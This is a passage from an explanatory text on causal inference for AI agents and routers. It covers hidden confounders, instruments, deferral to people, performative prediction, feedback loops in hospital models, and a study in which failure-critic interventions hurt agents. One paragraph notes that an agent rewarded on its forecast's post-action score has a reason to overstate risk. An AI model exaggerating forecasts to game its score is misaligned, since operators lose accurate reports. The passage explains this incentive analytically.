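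| Compare two dispatchers (an instrument) | About 8,500 tasks | The dispatchers get similar tasks and affect results only through the mode | Careful mode adds 8 points on the tasks they treat differently |
| Calculate ranges | An analyst's time | Γ is at most 16 | 34–77% for careful, 48–88% for fast |
| Leave the choice to the dispatcher | The dispatcher's time | The dispatcher uses the extra knowledge well | 68.5% of all tasks succeed |

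Once the log records each task's difficulty, the operator can calculate each mode's success rate separately for hard and easy tasks and average the two, since half of all tasks are hard. For careful mode, this gives (50% + 95%)/2, or 72.5%.

In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) tested corrections of this kind on routers. They had answers from 13 language models to each of 44,241 prompts, and simulated a log by keeping one answer per prompt, favoring models that had answered well. With cost ignored, a router trained on this log without a correction scored 66.9. Corrected versions scored between 83 and 85, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on every model's answers. But when cost mattered more, one of the corrected methods did worse than the uncorrected one. All the corrections assume that the query contains everything that influenced both the routing and the result.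 Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether logged queries do.

A rough measure of the hidden cause is sometimes enough. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a simulated pricing task in which a noisy measurement let a program correct for the confounding. In the dispatcher example, however, the label has to be very accurate. If it is right for 80% of tasks, the adjusted success rates are 63% for careful mode and 73% for fast mode, which is still the wrong order. At 90% accuracy, they are 66% and 68%. At 95%, careful mode finally comes out ahead, by 69% to 65%. So if an operator adds a field and the gap shrinks, a better measurement might shrink it further or reverse it.

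**Random assignment.** Random assignment gives both modes the same mix of tasks because it doesn't depend on how hard a task is, and it works even if nobody knows what the hidden cause is. With about 110 tasks in each mode, the difference of 12.5 points would be twice its standard error. Random assignment lowers the success rate slightly here, from 68.5% under the dispatcher to 66.3%, but it would do much more harm if a failure could injure someone. Randomly trying tasks that an agent normally declines, as suggested for selective labels, works for the same reason.

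An instrument is something, sometimes a chance event, that changes which action people take but has no other connection with the result. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses instruments to learn the effects of actions when confounders are hidden.

Suppose a second dispatcher works alternate shifts and is more cautious, sending 90% of hard tasks and 60% of easy ones to careful mode. On that dispatcher's shifts, the share of tasks sent to careful mode is 75% rather than 50%, and the success rate is 70.5% rather than 68.5%. Dividing the 2-point difference in success by the 25-point difference in careful mode use gives an effect of 8 points.

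This figure is lower than the average effect of 12.5 points because it describes only the tasks that the two dispatchers treat differently, most of which are easy. It is valid only if the cautious dispatcher would choose careful mode for every task that the other would send there. Because the difference is only 2 points, the operator needs about 4,200 tasks from each dispatcher to detect it. An instrument is therefore most useful when a large log already exists and an experiment is impossible.

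**Handing over.** If a person can see the hidden cause, the system can leave some decisions to that person. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range for the result of each action. The more these ranges overlap, the more likely the system is to hand over. In the dispatcher example, the ranges overlap widely, so the system would often hand over. An earlier method, *When to Act and When to Ask*, estimates the expected loss from each action and from a handover. Li and colleagues criticise it for relying on the raw result of each past case, which makes it sensitive to luck. Their method did better in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

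People's time is limited, so Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee study systems that may use a person's judgment for only a set share of the time. For example, a self-driving car might ask its driver for input during at most 10% of the journey. In their simulation, a 10% limit improved little on full automation, while a 90% limit did almost as well as asking every time.

Having more information does not guarantee better decisions. The dispatcher always knows which tasks are hard but still sends a fifth of them to fast mode, so leaving every choice to the dispatcher gives a lower success rate than always using careful mode. The emergency doctors in an earlier section also had useful information that a simple score lacked, yet decisions based on the score were right more often. The operator could instead ask the dispatcher to mark each task as hard or easy, then use the log to find which mode works better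 for each.

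## Predictions that change the outcomes they are scored on

People usually ask for a forecast so that they can act on it, and their action can change the result. Suppose a coding agent working alone fails 40% of tasks of one kind, and correctly forecasts this. The operator has an engineer help with every task whose forecast risk is above 30%, and the help halves the risk. The log then shows a 20% failure rate, so the forecast looks much too high. After retraining on the log, the agent forecasts 20%. That is below the threshold, so the engineer stops helping and the failure rate returns to 40%.

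| Version of the agent | Forecast risk | Does the engineer help? | Failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Second | 20% | No | 40% |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 20% |

No single forecast stays accurate under this rule, because a forecast above 30% leads to a failure rate of 20%, and a forecast of 30% or below leads to a failure rate of 40%. A longer log doesn't help, because each log is accurate for the period it covers. Frequent updates can keep up with ordinary drift, which happens regardless of the forecasts, but here each update causes the next change in the failure rate.

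The 40% forecast is self-defeating, because acting on it makes the predicted failure less likely. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. The paper calls any prediction that influences its own target performative.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

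The forecasts in the table swing back and forth because help starts abruptly at 30%. Suppose instead that the engineer gives more help as the forecast risk rises:

failure rate = 40% − 0.5 × forecast risk.

A forecast of 40% now leads to a failure rate of 20%. Repeated retraining gives forecasts of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, which eventually settle at about 26.7%. The failure rate is then also about 26.7%, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if, on the data that its own deployment produces, no other model would do better.

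They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes. The loss, or penalty for errors, has minimum curvature γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

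For a forecast of a single rate, scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if a one-point change in the forecast changes the failure rate by less than one point. In the gradual example, a one-point change in the forecast changes the failure rate by half a point, and the distance to 26.7% halves with each retraining. The threshold rule violates the condition because raising the forecast from 30% to 31% changes the failure rate by 20 points.

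A gradual response can also be too strong. If the failure rate is 60% − 1.25 × forecast risk, the stable forecast is again 26.7%, but retraining from 30% gives 22.5%, 31.9%, 20.2% and 34.8%, each further from the stable forecast than the last. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant of retraining that prevents large jumps between versions. In this example, moving halfway to each new estimate brings the forecast within a tenth of a percentage point of 26.7% after two updates.

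A stable forecast may not have the best score. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. In the first gradual example, the stable forecast of 26.7% has an expected Brier score of 0.196. The optimal forecast of 32.5% would bring more help and lower the failure rate to 23.75%, improving the score to 0.189. It overstates the risk by almost nine points but scores better because the extra help makes the results easier to predict. If an operator rewards an agent for the score its forecast gets after people have acted on it, the agent has a reason to exaggerate.

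Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other when the model affects the data only weakly and the loss meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the two can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges to the worst possible model.

People have long asked whether events that respond to predictions can be predicted accurately. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts generally could not be accurate. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast could influence events and still match them. Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when people respond abruptly at a threshold, such as when school counsellors give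 extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a cutoff.

The method randomizes its forecasts, like the online calibration methods in an earlier section. Under the engineer's rule, an agent could forecast a 30% chance of failure for a random half of its tasks and 31% for the other half. The first half would fail 40% of the time and the second half 20%, so 30% would fail overall, close to the average forecast of 30.5%. But half of the tasks would go without help for no good reason, and forecasting 40% for every task would keep failures at 20%.

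In a more extreme case from Perdomo, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomly states 50% or slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, the worst that any constant forecast can get in this case. A forecast of 0% would score 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

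Similar feedback arises when an agent learns from data that its own earlier policies produced. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster et al., 2026) proposes a way to limit the risk of each new policy. The method estimates each candidate's risk from the old data, weighted to account for the whole sequence of policies that produced it, and adds a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate of any candidate's risk. If the limit is 10% and the margin is 3 points, a policy with an estimated risk of 6% qualifies and one with 8% does not. If no candidate qualifies, the agent uses a fallback policy already known to be safe.

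An earlier method controlled only the expected risk, which could stay at 5% even if one policy in ten had a risk of 50% and the others had none. Guo and colleagues instead control the probability that the chosen policy exceeds the risk limit. Their method kept risk at the target level in tests on simulated choices, question answering and the filtering of medical claims. The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, and it assumes that the agent's policy doesn't affect which tasks arrive next.

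### Theory, simulation and practice in medicine

Hospitals have used prediction models to guide treatment for many years, and much of the research on how predictions change outcomes is about these models. Most of that research is theory and simulation.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. Suppose the two groups are equally large and have these survival rates:

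| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 40% | 20% |
| All patients: alive after six months | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model discriminates better after deployment because its use has harmed the patients it already rated less likely to survive. A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But retraining would correct the forecast to 20% and make withholding treatment look even more reasonable.

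The opposite can happen when a forecast triggers useful help. Suppose half of an agent's tasks fail 40% of the time and the rest 10%, and an engineer's help halves the risk of the harder ones. Overall failures fall from 25% to 15%, but AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two kinds of task are now more alike. An operator who watched only AUROC might abandon a system that was working. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in each case:

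| Who gets treatment or help after deployment | Before deployment | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at high risk | Nobody got it | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Cases at high risk | Everybody got it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Cases with good prospects | Nobody got it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Cases with good prospects | Everybody got it | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies only when the model divides cases into two groups, the mix of cases stays the same, and everyone previously got the same treatment. Under similar assumptions, the researchers prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either changed no decisions or changed them only where treatment had no effect. For example, if an engineer helps with every task that an agent gives a 40% chance of failure, and 40% of those tasks still fail, the help probably isn't working.

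*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how retraining can make the harm worse. In its hypothetical case, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital requires at least a 10% chance before it will use a machine that oxygenates the blood, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then gives similar patients a 0% chance. Even if the machine improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's records won't show it.

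Acting on a forecast can also hide its errors, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. Similarly, if an operator cancels every run with a forecast chance of success below 10% and logs it as a failure, those forecasts will all look correct in the log, whether or not the runs would have failed if allowed to continue.

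Simulations give some idea of how large these effects could be. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems to simulate doctors acting on predictions. They varied how often the doctors acted on them and how well the treatments worked. With a model's threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, they measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

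- When they retrained a model of mortality once after simulated use, its specificity fell by 9% to 39%.
- When they built the mortality model after a model of kidney injury was already in use, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
- When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

One model can spoil the data for another that predicts a different outcome. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that when a model prompts treatment that prevents sepsis, the treatment also prevents some deaths, so a mortality model trained later learns from records that the first model has altered. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. Their results depend on assumptions about how doctors respond to predictions, and hospitals rarely know this in advance.

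There is much less evidence from systems in actual use. In Scotland, family doctors can see SPARRA scores, which predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this as a practical problem in developing version 4, because doctors might already be acting on version 3's scores. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months while their models and thresholds stayed fixed. It attributes the changes it observed to conditions after deployment, but these can include new kinds of patients and new working habits as well as responses to the predictions.

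### When warnings make an agent fail

Software agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can run the same task with and without an intervention. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues did this in *The Intervention Paradox* (February 2026). They trained a small critic to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks that were not in its training data.

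When the critic's forecast risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could step in up to three times per run. The researchers tested each response with and without recalibrating the critic, on three agents and three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA has research tasks that require tools, and ALFWorld is the simulated home from an earlier section. The table compares each agent's success rate on its own with its rate under the best of the four combinations.

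| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57% → 55% | 70% → 70% | 64% → 38% |
| GAIA | 19% → 15% | 34% → 31% | 47% → 17% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

An accurate critic can do harm because intervening has two effects. It rescues some runs that would have failed and disrupts some that would have succeeded. If *p* is the failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failing runs it rescues and *d* the share of good runs it disrupts, then

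change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Suppose 30% of runs fail, and intervening rescues 20% of those but disrupts 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 runs, it rescues 6 and spoils 7, so it does net harm. It helps only if

p > d/(r + d),

which in this example means a failure rate above 33%.

On one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own. Intervening fixed 7 of its 42 failures but made 11 of its successes fail, leaving 54 correct. At those rates, intervening would have helped only if Qwen had failed on more than 53% of the questions on its own.

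All the losses on HotPotQA came from runs in which the agent had the right answer within its first steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it failed because it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English term the question required. MiniMax often ran out of steps, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%. The false alarms caused the failures they predicted, but an ordinary log would show only a warning followed by a failure, and retraining the critic on that log would reinforce the mistaken warnings.

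A better critic would not have helped much. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 49% of the time with random interventions and 51% with the critic's, when both intervened equally often. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Always choosing the better of two runs per task would have added 7 to 11 points, but this doubles the computation and requires a perfect judge.

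Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks before using such a system. In their ALFWorld trial, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and intervening rescued 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes. At those rates, intervening helps overall only when the failure rate exceeds a threshold of 82%, so they correctly expected a gain. But the 56% is very uncertain because there were so few successes to disrupt. A rescue rate of 7% instead of 12% would also have raised the threshold to 89% and reduced the expected gain to close to zero. The full test showed a gain of 2.8 points, which was near the limit of what it could detect.

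The formula is accounting, so it must hold whenever its numbers all come from the same paired runs. Yet the paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA include more rescues than disruptions for GLM and Qwen, whose success rates did not rise on either benchmark. The success rates are therefore better evidence than the paper's rescue and disruption rates for each agent. The study also tested only two simple responses, and more specific advice might disrupt fewer runs.

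### Separating the forecast from the decision

The first remedy is to log every intervention. In the opening example, an entry that reads "forecast 40%, succeeded" doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or the engineer prevented a failure. Balcarcel and colleagues also advise recording how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations. If doctors follow them closely and the predicted events stop happening, the model's apparent errors may be a sign that the interventions worked.

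Once the log identifies the outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, an analyst can give them less weight, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. But if the engineer helps with every high-risk task, setting aside the helped tasks leaves no high-risk tasks to learn from.

The operator can fill this gap by withholding help from a random group, as long as a failure would do little harm. Suppose 1,000 tasks have a forecast risk of 40%, and the engineer helps with all but 100 chosen at random. About 40 of those 100 tasks fail, as do about 180 of the 900 helped tasks. The 40% failure rate without help confirms the forecast. Help halves that rate to 20%, and the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 10 points. Withholding help causes about 20 extra failures. The operator should keep withholding help from a small group, because the agent and the help may both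 change.

Hospitals often can't withhold treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or teams get the model, then comparing how the two groups' patients do. This measures whether using the model improves results, which its accuracy can't show. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive, sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

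Another remedy is to forecast the result under each possible action. The agent would state a 40% risk without help and a 20% risk with it. The operator would compare only the 40% figure with the 30% threshold, and would update that figure only with results from tasks that got no help. The figure would stay at 40%, so the engineer would keep helping and the cycle in the opening example would end.

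Forecasting the failure rate both with and without help also shows where help prevents the most failures. Suppose one kind of task fails 50% of the time alone and 48% with help, and another fails 25% of the time alone and 5% with help. With a 30% threshold, the engineer helps with the first kind, preventing 2 failures per 100 tasks, but not with the second, where help would prevent 20.

These forecasts need results for both actions, ideally from random assignment. If an engineer chooses which tasks to help with based on something the log omits, the two figures will be wrong for the same reasons as in the dispatcher example in the last section. Operators of software agents can often avoid this problem by restoring a task's starting state and trying both actions, but hospitals can't do this with patients.
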